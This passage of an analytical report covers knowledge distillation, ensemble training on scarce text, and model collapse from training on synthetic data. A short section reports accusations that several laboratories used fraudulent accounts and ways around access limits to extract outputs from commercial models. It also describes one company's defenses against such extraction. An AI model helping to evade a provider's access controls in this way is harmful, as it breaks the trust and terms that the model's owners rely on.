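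This use makes economic sense because the company has already trained the large model, to sell or to use internally, and can spread the cost of computing its probabilities over several students. How much text this saves depends on how heavily the company would otherwise have overtrained the small model. For a lightly trained model, halving the text is plausible. Meta's heavily overtrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had a text penalty of only about 0.03, so a teacher would have helped little.

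Distillation of this kind can improve the best model on sale without improving the best model in existence. The leading laboratories have unreleased models that are stronger than their released ones, and they could use any of these to teach the next product. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, because the companies don't say which released models are students.

### Learning from rivals' models

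A company without a strong model can learn from a rival's. Most rivals sell their model's answers but not its probabilities, so this is usually sequence distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given, and others asked it to grade answers, which supplies rewards for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

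Other accounts support this. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits, according to Just Security. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, add that Google published similar evidence at about the same time. In September, Anthropic accused seven China-based laboratories of distilling Claude and attributed one campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output to train Chinese ones. These documents matter because they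 come from the Chinese side, whereas the other accounts come from companies with a commercial interest in stopping the practice.

These campaigns produce little text compared with what pretraining uses. Nobody has published the length of the exchanges, but at 5,000 tokens each, the 16 million found by February would total 80 billion tokens, or 0.24% of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used to pretrain its largest 2026 model. The Alibaba campaign would total about 755 billion, or 2.3%. If the exchanges were ten times longer, as sessions with coding agents can be, the Alibaba campaign would supply less than a quarter of the tokens for that pretraining run. All of the companies named still need trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

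The three campaigns concentrated on gaining skill in reasoning, coding and tool use, where copying a solution takes far less compute than finding one. That saving in compute is large for a company short of chips, and it explains how a few billion tokens can matter to a model trained on trillions.

How much they matter is unknown. Anthropic claims that the rapid advances of these laboratories depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it is not neutral, because it uses this claim to argue for the chip export controls it supports. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of the same practice, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of these disclosures measures its share in China's progress. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that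 American developers also now build products on Chinese open models. Anyone can download and run an open model and use its full probabilities for logit distillation, which a rival's paid service rarely allows.

### How far behind the followers are

If learning from leading models works, followers should stay close behind them, and they have. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days earlier a publicly sold proprietary model had first reached the same score as each major open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The scores come from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time.

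| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

By December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, simply because 29 days had passed since its weights came out. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, similarly put Chinese open models four months behind.

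*美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks twelfth on Artificial Analysis's main index, with a score of 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. The same Kimi model ranked fourth on the previous version of the index, before the firm revised it in late October to include more real software engineering, scientific work and unpublished questions. 祁 argues that the new tests expose a gap that the old ones hid. That is plausible, and it would fit a model that had copied a teacher's skills in the areas its queries covered and was weaker elsewhere. But a single change of test can't establish this explanation, because a less capable model would also fall back on harder questions.

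The lags do not isolate the effect of distillation either, because money, talent, chips and shared research all affect how closely a company can follow. Meta was only 71 days behind in 2024, and Amazon, an American company with ample access to chips, has the longest lag in the table.

Anthropic may have started a better test of how much followers depend on distillation. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, it reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too soon afterwards to show much effect. If other American companies make similar cuts and the lag at release grows well beyond three months for models trained in 2027, distillation probably explains much of why the followers had been so close. If the lag stays the same, the followers had other ways to keep up.

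### Whether any of this moves the leader

Learning from a rival's model helps the leading model less than it helps others, because the leader has no better model to learn from. A weaker rival may still have skills that the leader lacks, and some students beat their teachers in Busbridge and colleagues' runs, but only within limits and only when the student was the larger model. To get a better teacher, the leading company has to pay for the text and compute to train one. Distillation between companies therefore does not delay the data wall for the leader, though it may push the leader to spend more on staying ahead.

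How much a follower relies on distillation affects what would happen if the leaders slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates Chinese capabilities built from domestic chips, talent and data from those derived from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. It argues that the present gap is a poor guide to how large the gap would be if American companies deliberately paused. The distillation scaling law suggests that a follower that only imitated would approach the leader's last available model and level off near it, while one with its own chips, text and supply of checkable problems could keep improving.

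## Whether distillation can get more from a fixed amount of text

At the data wall, any teacher a leading company builds will have been trained on the same text as the student. Distillation can therefore help only if the student learns something from that text that the teacher missed, which is impossible according to a well-known argument.

### The argument from information theory

1. A teacher's parameters depend only on its corpus, its design and random choices during training.
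2. Its predictions, and any text it writes, depend only on those parameters and on more random choices.
3. Random choices carry no information about the world.
4. A student that already has the corpus therefore learns nothing more about the world from the teacher's output.
5. So the student can't predict new text better than a model trained on the corpus alone.

Steps 2 to 4 are a case of a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If W is the world, C the corpus, G the teacher's output and I the amount of information one thing carries about another, then

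I(W; C and G) = I(W; C)

Steps 1 to 4 are sound, but step 5 does not follow from them. The theorem limits what a perfect learner could get from the corpus, and a network trained in the ordinary way gets less than that.

For example, suppose a corpus records 100 tosses of a biased coin, and each learner can use only ten of them. One learner's estimate of the chance of heads will typically be wrong by about 15 percentage points. Ten learners that use different tosses make different errors, so the average of their estimates is typically wrong by only 5 points, as if one learner had used all 100. A student trained on that average gets the better estimate without any new tosses. An eleventh learner would add nothing, because the other ten have already used every toss in the corpus.

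Distillation on a fixed corpus can therefore recover some of what ordinary training fails to learn from the text. The amount it can recover depends on how much ordinary training misses.

### Stronger weight decay

Kim and colleagues measured that waste on 200 million tokens of web text from DCLM. They put no limit on compute and looked for the lowest loss they could reach on new text from the same source.

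Under the standard recipe, they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A 600-million-parameter model reached the lowest loss, 3.75. Too many passes or too many parameters raised the loss, as Chai and Xiong also found with a fixed recipe.

The models were memorising their text, and much stronger weight decay largely prevented this. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step:

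new value = old value × (1 − learning rate × weight decay) + the step's adjustment

Under weight decay, a parameter keeps its size only if training on the text keeps pushing it in the same direction. This favours patterns that recur across many pages over details of a single page. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the best setting for the two largest models was 3.2. At the learning rate the team used for those models, a parameter that training no longer reinforced would lose half its value in about 220 steps at 3.2, compared with about 6,900 steps at 0.1. Because 6,900 steps is longer than the whole run, the usual setting had little effect on the models.

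When the team tuned weight decay, learning rate and passes together for each model size, larger models always did better. With N in billions of parameters, the loss followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The 3.43 is an estimate for an infinitely large model. The 1.4-billion-parameter model came within about 0.04 of it.

Later work also found that strong weight decay helps. Xu and colleagues trained a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million unique tokens and cut its loss from 3.88 to 3.42 by tuning weight decay along with the other settings. Lovelace and colleagues found that a weight decay of 1.0 reduced the penalty for repeating data by about 70%.

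Xu and colleagues gained a little more by training on a second copy of each passage with random tokens hidden. The improvement was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text, enough to cover 0.4 years of growth in demand for text, but each training step required more compute.

### Averaging several models

The team then trained several models on the same 200 million tokens, each with its own random starting parameters and order of text, and averaged their logits. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit of 3.43 for a single model of any size.

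The best members for a large ensemble were not the best single models. They did better with twice as many passes and half the weight decay, which made each one overfit more. One such member had a loss of 3.71, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size, but the members' errors partly cancelled. For an ensemble of K members, the published losses roughly fit

L = 3.27 + 0.44/K

This gives 3.49 for two members and 3.33 for eight, close to the measured 3.32. With an unlimited number of members, the estimate is 3.27, and it falls to 3.17 if their size also grows without limit.

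To turn these losses into data multipliers, the team trained the standard recipe on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve of loss against text. The curves for the different recipes had exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 and levelled off at losses of 1.89 to 1.96. Taking the middle of both ranges, the multiplier for a loss of 3.17 is

((3.75 − 1.92) / (3.17 − 1.92))^(1/0.235) ≈ 5.1

The published multiplier is 5.17, so the standard recipe would need about a billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.17. That token count is within the range the team tested. The loss of 3.17 is less certain because it comes from one extrapolation on top of another. The best ensemble the team trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, had a multiplier of 3.75 (the standard recipe's loss is also 3.75, by coincidence).

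### Distilling the ensemble into one model

To avoid running eight models for every answer, Kim and colleagues used sequence distillation to put the ensemble's gains into a single model:

1. They trained eight models of 300 million parameters on the 200 million tokens.
2. The models wrote 10 billion tokens of new text, with no prompt.
3. A fresh 300-million-parameter student trained on nine parts of this text to one part of the real text.

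The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for an ordinary model of the same size and 3.32 for the ensemble, so the student kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. It averaged 62.2% on three question-answering tests, compared with 60.7% for a single 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with strong weight decay.

Self-distillation also worked. The teacher was a single 300-million-parameter model with a loss of 3.71, and its student reached 3.44 when half of the student's training text was real. A student trained for the same number of tokens on only text the teacher generated did much worse, at 4.07. That fits the information argument, because the teacher has already lost some of what the corpus contained, and a student that also trains on real text can learn things the teacher missed.

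The gap between the teacher's 3.71 and the student's 3.44 overstates the gain, because the teacher was one of the deliberately overfitted ensemble members. The best ordinary model reached 3.57, and measured against that fairer baseline the gain is 0.13.

The next table lists the data multipliers in order. The team published 2.29, 3.75 and 5.17, and the others come from the curve above.

| Recipe, on 200 million unique tokens | Loss | Data multiplier | Years covered |
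|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 3.75 | 1 | 0 |
| One 300-million-parameter model, strong weight decay | 3.57 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Self-distilled student of the same size | 3.43 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| One infinitely large model, strong weight decay (estimate) | 3.43 | 2.29 | 1.2 |
| Student of the eight-model ensemble | 3.36 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| The eight-model ensemble itself | 3.32 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Five models of 1.4 billion parameters | about 3.26 | 3.75 | 1.9 |
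| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models (estimate) | 3.17 | 5.17 | 2.4 |

Weight decay accounts for a factor of about 2.3 in the headline multiplier of 5.17, and ensembling accounts for the rest. Distillation mainly makes the ensemble's gain practical to use. For a model of fixed size that already has strong weight decay, distilling the ensemble had the same effect as training on about 1.8 times as much text, and self-distillation about 1.5 times, or 0.8 and 0.5 years respectively.

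These years come on top of the 2028 forecast, because the standard recipe and the forecast both already include repeating text. But it would be wrong to multiply 5.17 by the factors from other studies. For example, repeatedly rewriting a fixed corpus gave a factor of four to six, partly because the model it was compared with overfitted badly. Stronger weight decay might have recovered some of that gain.

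### Why separately trained models learn different things

Kim and colleagues explain the benefit of ensembles with Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's multi-view theory. It applies when any one of several features is usually enough to classify an example, but using all of them is best. A single model tends to learn only some of the features, and which ones it learns depends on chance.

Suppose that either of two clues is enough to identify the next word in some sentences, and that 80% of these sentences contain both clues, 10% contain only clue A and 10% contain only clue B. A model that learns clue A first gets 90% of them right. It then has little to gain from learning clue B, and with enough passes over the text it memorises the remaining sentences instead, so it fails on new sentences that contain only clue B. A model from another training run may learn clue B first, and averaging the two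 models' predictions gives the right word in every sentence.

Distillation can pass both clues to one student. The ensemble writes many new sentences that each contain only one clue, too many to memorise, so the student has to learn each clue. On this account, self-distillation works like a small ensemble, because the student learns the teacher's clues and picks up others from the real text and its own random starting weights.

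One of the team's experiments fits the theory well. Ten models trained jointly to improve their average prediction did only 0.02 better than a single model. Once the group gets the answer right, joint training doesn't push a second model to learn clue B. Mixture-of-experts models also train all their parts together, so they probably don't provide the benefit of an ensemble.

A simpler explanation is that each run makes random errors and averaging cancels them, as with the coin. Random errors would also shrink in proportion to 1/K, so the ensemble results fit both explanations. Which one is right matters for large models. If the runs disagree mainly because text is scarce, they will agree more as the corpus grows, and averaging them will help less. If each run keeps missing different clues however much text there is, the gain could last.

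### Mathematics with 4 billion tokens instead of 73 billion

The team also used these methods to continue pretraining Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on mathematical web pages, using only 4 billion tokens of a 73-billion-token collection. The scores below are averages over three mathematics tests.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, reference settings | 30.6% |
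| Same text, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| Same text, several passes | 35.8% |
| Same text, ensemble of eight models | 40.6% |
| All 73 billion tokens, reference settings | 39.2% |

The ensemble beat the model that had about 17.5 times as much text. That factor would cover 4.1 years of growth in demand, but the comparison favours the ensemble because the run on all 73 billion tokens used the reference settings, and smaller batches alone had raised the score on the 4 billion tokens by 3.9 points. The ensemble also takes eight times as much compute to run, and the team did not distil it into one model. Llama had already been trained on trillions of tokens before the test began, and strong weight decay did not help here. The result suggests that a developer can get much more out of a small specialised collection, but it is little evidence about training a model from scratch.

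### Larger corpora and better-read teachers

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, ran a test on 250 times as much text. Their 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu in a single pass. One of its teachers was the same size and had trained on the same number of tokens. Mixing logit distillation with the ordinary loss lowered the student's perplexity by 1.0% on text like its training data and by an average of 3.5% on 11 other collections.

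The 1.0% gain is small. Lu and Liu also trained the same design on 80 billion tokens without a teacher, and its perplexity fell from 12.2 to 11.5. By interpolation, using the teacher helped about as much as adding a tenth more text, which would cover about six weeks of growth in demand. This estimate may be too high, because the teacher and student were trained on different random samples from the same pool, so the teacher's training data included pages that the student's did not.

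Two differences may explain why this gain is so much smaller than the one from self-distillation on 200 million tokens. First, the larger student had about 29 unique tokens per parameter and trained on them once, while the smaller one had fewer than one per parameter and trained on them 16 times. A model with plenty of text for its size memorises little, which leaves less for a teacher to improve. Second, sequence distillation gave the smaller student billions of tokens of new text, while logit distillation gave the larger one none.

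In *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) give further evidence that teachers matter more when text is scarce. They trained 135-million-parameter students for 4.2 billion tokens, either on fresh text or on 262 million unique tokens repeated 16 times. A teacher lowered the loss by 0.017 on fresh text, and by 0.061 on repeated text even with stronger weight decay. This supports the suggestion from work on images that distillation works better when a model goes over a small dataset many times.

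Their teacher, however, was SmolLM2, which had been trained on trillions of other tokens. The best student trained on 262 million unique tokens reached a slightly lower loss (about 3.147) than a student trained without a teacher on 16 times as much unique text (3.154). This apparent 16-fold multiplier depends on text outside the corpus.

Cai and colleagues also found a way for the student to learn more from the same teacher. In the first half of training, they added random noise to the token inputs of both models, so the student learned how the teacher responds to text that isn't in the corpus. This lowered the loss by a further 0.020 to 0.023 on repeated text. Most of the benefit came from adding noise to the teacher's input, and the same noise without a teacher lowered the loss by only 0.008. The method could in principle work with a teacher trained on the student's own corpus, but nobody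 has published that test.

### From 1.6 billion tokens to trillions

Kim and colleagues repeated their main comparison on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the multiplier stayed above five as compute grew without limit. They expect it to persist at larger scales because the fitted curves for their recipes have nearly the same exponent and level off at nearly the same loss. If both were exactly equal, the multiplier would be the same at every scale.

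The roughly 100 trillion unique usable tokens are about 60,000 times the size of the largest corpus tested. On the same curves, the removable loss at that scale would be about 0.084 under the standard recipe and 0.057 under the combined one, an advantage of 0.027. But the estimates of where the curves level off differ by as much as 0.07, so a small error in them could remove the advantage or more than double it. The curves therefore can't show whether the method would still help at that scale.

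Model size is another obstacle. The main experiments used about 1.4 parameters per unique token. Keeping that ratio at 100 trillion tokens would require a dense model of 140 trillion parameters. For years, developers will have far fewer parameters per token, closer to the conditions under which Lu and Liu found a gain of about a tenth.

The method also takes a great deal of compute. The published settings imply roughly these amounts for the eight-model ensemble and its student:

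| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training eight teachers, 32 passes each | 9.6 × 10^19 |
| Writing 10 billion tokens | 0.6 × 10^19 |
| Training the student on 33.4 billion tokens | 6.0 × 10^19 |
| Total | 1.6 × 10^20 |

That is 27 times as much compute as training one model of the same size with strong weight decay, and about 430 times as much as a single pass over the text. Under the compute-optimal rule, a developer with unlimited text and 27 times as much compute would train on 5.2 times as much text. Distilling the ensemble improved the model only as much as having 1.8 times as much text would. So even if the gain holds at larger scale, it would ease the shortage of text but not keep progress on its earlier trend.

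The full procedure takes too much compute for now at the largest scale. Training a dense model of 5 trillion parameters on one pass through 100 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10^27 operations, and the full procedure would take 430 times that, or 1.3 × 10^30. If the largest runs keep growing 4.3-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's, they will reach that figure in about 2031. A developer would presumably use fewer teachers and fewer passes, and accept a smaller gain.

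### Whether the gains repeat

A company could use its distilled student as the next teacher. The coin example suggests that the gains would shrink with each round, since every round draws on the same limited corpus. If each round works like adding a member to an ensemble, the ensemble formula also predicts shrinking gains. Adding a second member lowers the loss by 0.22, while adding a ninth lowers it by only 0.006.

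Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *q0*, where they trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of FineWeb. They used snapshot ensembling, as in the experiments on molecules, to get many copies of the model from each run. After the first eight cycles, each new copy trained partly on the previous copy's probabilities, for 56 rounds in each of two runs. The final ensemble had a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.028 without distillation.

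On the team's reference curve, that difference is equivalent to training on about 1.1 times as much text, so all 56 rounds together covered less than two months of growth in demand. Distillation made successive copies more similar, which reduced the benefit of averaging them, but it improved each copy by more than enough to compensate. Because each copy started from a slightly disturbed version of the previous one and not from scratch, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of repeated distillation.

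Adding compute also brought diminishing returns. The main version used 256 passes over the text, and a larger one used 960 passes, with five runs instead of two. The larger version took nearly four times the compute but lowered the loss only from 3.003 to 2.987, about the same improvement as training on 8% more text.

Mandal and colleagues report a total multiplier of 12.9, much larger than 5.17, but they measure it against a weaker reference, an open recipe called nanochat. On 100 million tokens, nanochat reached a loss of 4.73, while the team's own model reached 3.80 after one ordinary pass and 3.37 after four. That four-pass model already has a multiplier of 4.0 on the nanochat curve, so the ensemble is worth about 3.2 times as much text as ordinary repetition. This is close to the 3.75 of the best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained. The two teams got similar gains with different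 recipes and web collections, but both used tiny corpora, and the larger of the two results still requires running many models at once.

### A run that would settle it

A decisive experiment would use a corpus of a trillion unique tokens and train models of 50 billion parameters, which gives the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. No model that had read anything else could write text or supply probabilities. The developer would compare:

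- a single model, with the best weight decay and number of passes
- a student of the same size, distilled from several models trained on the same trillion tokens, with real text mixed in
- single models trained with equal care on 2 trillion and 4 trillion unique tokens, as a yardstick

If the student matched the model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the multiplier would be two, and distillation would cover one year. The single models need to be tuned, because otherwise the comparison would credit distillation with gains that weight decay can produce alone. The developer should measure loss on prose and code separately, and then use the student as the teacher for a second round.

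With four teachers that each read the corpus four times, and a student that trains on the equivalent of 16 passes, the distillation arm would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly what DeepSeek used to pretrain its largest 2026 model. Running the same comparison on 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, with models scaled in proportion, would take little extra compute and show how the multiplier changes with corpus size. If it stayed near two at all three sizes, that would be good evidence that distillation can delay the data wall. A fall towards 1.1 would mean that the gains on 200 million tokens came mostly from how little text there was.

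## Whether training on model output degrades later models

Rewriting, distillation and self-distillation all involve training on model output. If each round makes models a little worse and the damage adds up, which researchers call model collapse, none of these methods can replace human text for long.

### The experiment behind the worry

The best-known evidence comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they repeated a loop:

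1. The current model reads each 64-token block of the original text and writes the next 64 tokens.
2. The continuations form a new dataset as large as the original.
3. The next model trains on the new dataset.

When later models trained on none of the original text, perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28, which adds about 0.34 to the loss. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Later generations increasingly wrote passages that the first model would have rated very likely, so unusual text was disappearing. They also made new errors, writing some passages that the first model would never have produced.

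The damage was much smaller when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text. The team generated the training text with beam search, which probably made the damage worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing words at random, so it removes variety before training starts. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) adds that the perplexity in these runs leveled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

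### Estimating an average over many generations

A simple example shows why keeping the original data matters. Suppose real measurements follow a bell curve with a true average of 0 and a known standard deviation of 1. The first model estimates the average from m = 100 real samples. The estimate has variance 1/m, or 0.01, so its typical error is 0.1.

If the developer now discards the real data, the second model learns from 100 samples drawn around the first model's estimate. It inherits the first model's error and adds an independent one of the same size. After n generations the errors have piled up:

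variance = n/m

If the developer keeps everything, the second model trains on 100 real and 100 synthetic samples. The new error affects only half of the pool, so it shifts the average by half as much and adds only a quarter as much variance. The third batch is a third of the pool and adds a ninth, and so on:

variance = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)/m

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many generations follow. The table gives each model's variance as a multiple of the first model's. The middle column shows the case where a developer discards the real data but increases the size of each synthetic dataset in proportion to the generation number.

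| Generation | Real data discarded | Real data discarded, synthetic data growing | Everything kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, proved that the same limit holds for a large family of statistical models when the datasets are large, and that it applies to cross-entropy loss as well as to the estimates. They also simulated a developer who keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. Over 100 generations the variance seemed to level off above π²/6 (about 1.645), though they could not tell whether it would stay there.

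Keeping all the data prevents collapse in this example, but the synthetic data never helps. The hundredth model has 10,000 samples and performs worse than the first, which had 100. Its data multiplier is about 0.61, which would set a developer back by nearly nine months of growth in demand. The gains from synthetic text in earlier sections must therefore come from something the example leaves out, such as a network that learns little from one pass over a page, or a program that checks the answers.

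Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing training data with model output against adding the output to it. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, starting from TinyStories, a corpus of 470 million tokens of stories for young children. Each generation produced a new dataset of the same size. When it replaced the old data, the loss rose for every model size and sampling temperature tested, and it rose faster at the lower temperature, which makes text less varied. By the eighth generation the largest model was producing made-up words such as "possibilitant". When the new data was added to the old, the loss stayed level or fell.

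This is good evidence about the loop but weaker evidence about human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories. In a parallel test on photographs of faces, the error rose slowly even when the team kept all the data. The generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but they lost smaller details such as glasses.

### Whether a small share of synthetic text stops scaling

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion. They studied linear regression on a mixture of real examples and synthetic ones that follow a slightly wrong rule. With plenty of data, the error is roughly

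error = σ² × d/n + p² × c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, d is the number of parameters, n is the number of examples, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how wrong the synthetic rule is. More data shrinks only the first term, so if p stays fixed, the error stops falling at p² × c². The team says a synthetic share as small as 1% can cause this.

How soon the loss levels off matters more than whether it does. With σ² = 1 and c² = 0.1, the two terms are equal at 100,000 examples per parameter if 1% of the data is synthetic, at 1,000 if 10% is, and at about 90 if a third is. At the ratios developers now use, 1% would hardly matter. If language models behaved like this, a share of a third would do the most harm to small, heavily overtrained models. In the team's test with a 124-million-parameter language model, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from extra tokens.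 The team expects the loss to level off eventually, but it did not do so in these runs.

Much of the dispute comes from differing definitions of collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called that collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that collapse had not occurred. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. At the data wall, the useful comparison is with a model trained on the available human text alone, because no more human text exists. In Roberts and colleagues' largest run, training on a mixture that was one-third rewritten text gave better results than training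 on the human text alone.

The other disagreement is about the source of the synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that its errors never shrink, while in the bell-curve example each model is as good as its data allows. Theory from 2025 and 2026 shows that whether models collapse depends heavily on this difference. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) proves that under standard statistical assumptions, keeping all data prevents collapse even as the real share shrinks towards zero, provided that the number of samples grows slightly with the number of generations. It also gives artificial cases that break those assumptions, where collapse can come arbitrarily fast.

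*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies the case closest to scraping the web, where each generation adds a new batch of real and model-made samples that can't be told apart. For normally distributed data, the estimates converge on the true values with any fixed share of real samples above zero. The real share can even approach zero if it shrinks slowly enough.

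Model-made samples slow learning much more once they exceed half of each batch. Below half, halving the squared error takes twice as much data, the same as with purely real data. At 75% it takes four times as much, at 90% it takes 32 times, and at 99% about 10^15 times. At 90%, the error also rises by a quarter before it starts to fall. A perfect detector of model-made samples would therefore help little when they make up less than half of each batch, but a great deal when they make up more. After a million samples at 90% to 95%, discarding the model-made ones would make the rest about a thousand times more useful.

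Their result depends on a model that can match the truth exactly once it has enough data, and a neural network may have faults that more data does not remove. When Turgeman and Tirer trained a small image generator in the same way, quality improved at every share below 100%, but at a high share the improvement later stopped, which their theory does not predict. They suggest their simple training method caused this. A lasting fault of the kind Dohmatob and colleagues assume would have the same effect, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

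### Lost variety, copied errors and inherited habits

"Collapse" also covers kinds of damage with different causes and remedies. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang et al., 2025) lists a gradual drift away from the real distribution, a loss of rare material, and the amplification of a model's flaws and quirks. It calls the conditions under which these appear in large-scale training an open research question.

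Rare material disappears first when models train on model output. Suppose that every model reproduces its training text perfectly on average and writes a new corpus of the same size, which replaces the old one. Chance alone still removes facts that few pages mention. The table shows the probability that a fact has vanished.

| Mentions in the human corpus | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
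|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Complete collapse, in which every document is the same, takes far longer. Schaeffer and colleagues show that in this kind of model, the number of generations before it happens grows with the size of the corpus multiplied by its variety. With about a quadrillion tokens of text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. A model could therefore lose many obscure facts while its average loss hardly changed. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some facts to disappear this way in practice but say the extent is unclear. Keeping the human corpus prevents the facts from disappearing, although each becomes a smaller share of the training text as synthetic text accumulates.

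A model can learn factual errors from another model's output in a single generation, even if the human text stays in the training data. If the better text-generating model in Yang and colleagues' bootstrapping study wrote 30% of a corpus, about 3.2% of all its documents would contain factual errors, compared with 1.8% if people had written them all. Scattered errors do limited harm because correct pages outnumber them. An error that the generating model repeats whenever a subject comes up does much more harm, especially if few human-written pages cover the subject.

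A model can also pass on habits that are not errors, such as favourite phrases, a tone or a slant on disputed questions. A student might come to resemble its teacher even if every document were accurate and the content varied. Kang and colleagues note that later models may copy and amplify such quirks. Checking answers does little to prevent this, since a program that accepts correct mathematics accepts it in any style. Distillation is especially prone to the problem because it trains the student to imitate the teacher, and Busbridge and colleagues' larger students drifted back towards their teachers.

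How developers make synthetic text affects all three problems. When a model rewrites a human document, the facts come mostly from the source. Tramel reports that in Kang and colleagues' experiments, rewritten text caused no degradation, while textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch caused it when its share was high. Mixing in human text helps in a similar way. Kim and colleagues found that self-distillation lowered the loss only if the student also trained on real text.

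### AI-written pages on the web

Developers can control the synthetic text they make, but not the synthetic text that other people publish. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI text is on the web by running AI detectors on 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 Common Crawl archives dated 2019 to 2026. They corrected for the detectors' mistakes using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. The table gives the share of pages in August 2026 that a model had written or edited.

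| Pages | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| All pages with at least 500 characters of text | 24% |
| English only | 33% |
| No English | 17% |
| .com addresses | 30% |
| .edu and .gov addresses | 6% |
| Sites that other sites link to most | 12% |
| Least-linked sites | 28% |

The overall share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years. These figures include pages that a person wrote and a model revised, so the share of wholly synthetic text is lower.

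New pages must contain more AI text than the average page, because the average includes pages that are many years old. At the recent rate, the overall share was about 16% in August 2025. If a fifth of the pages in a crawl were new or rewritten during the following year and the rest stayed the same, about 56% of those pages must have contained AI text to bring the overall share to 24%. If a third were new or rewritten, the figure would be 40%. New web text is therefore probably close to the halfway point beyond which, in Turgeman and Tirer's theory, unlabelled synthetic data starts to slow learning. The slowdown is small just past that point. At 56%, halving the error takes 2.2 times as much data instead of twice as much.

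Ordinary pretraining filters were not built to catch AI-written text, and they probably give fluent AI-written pages high scores. Preferring well-linked, educational and government sites would reduce the share of AI-written text, but would also discard most of the web.

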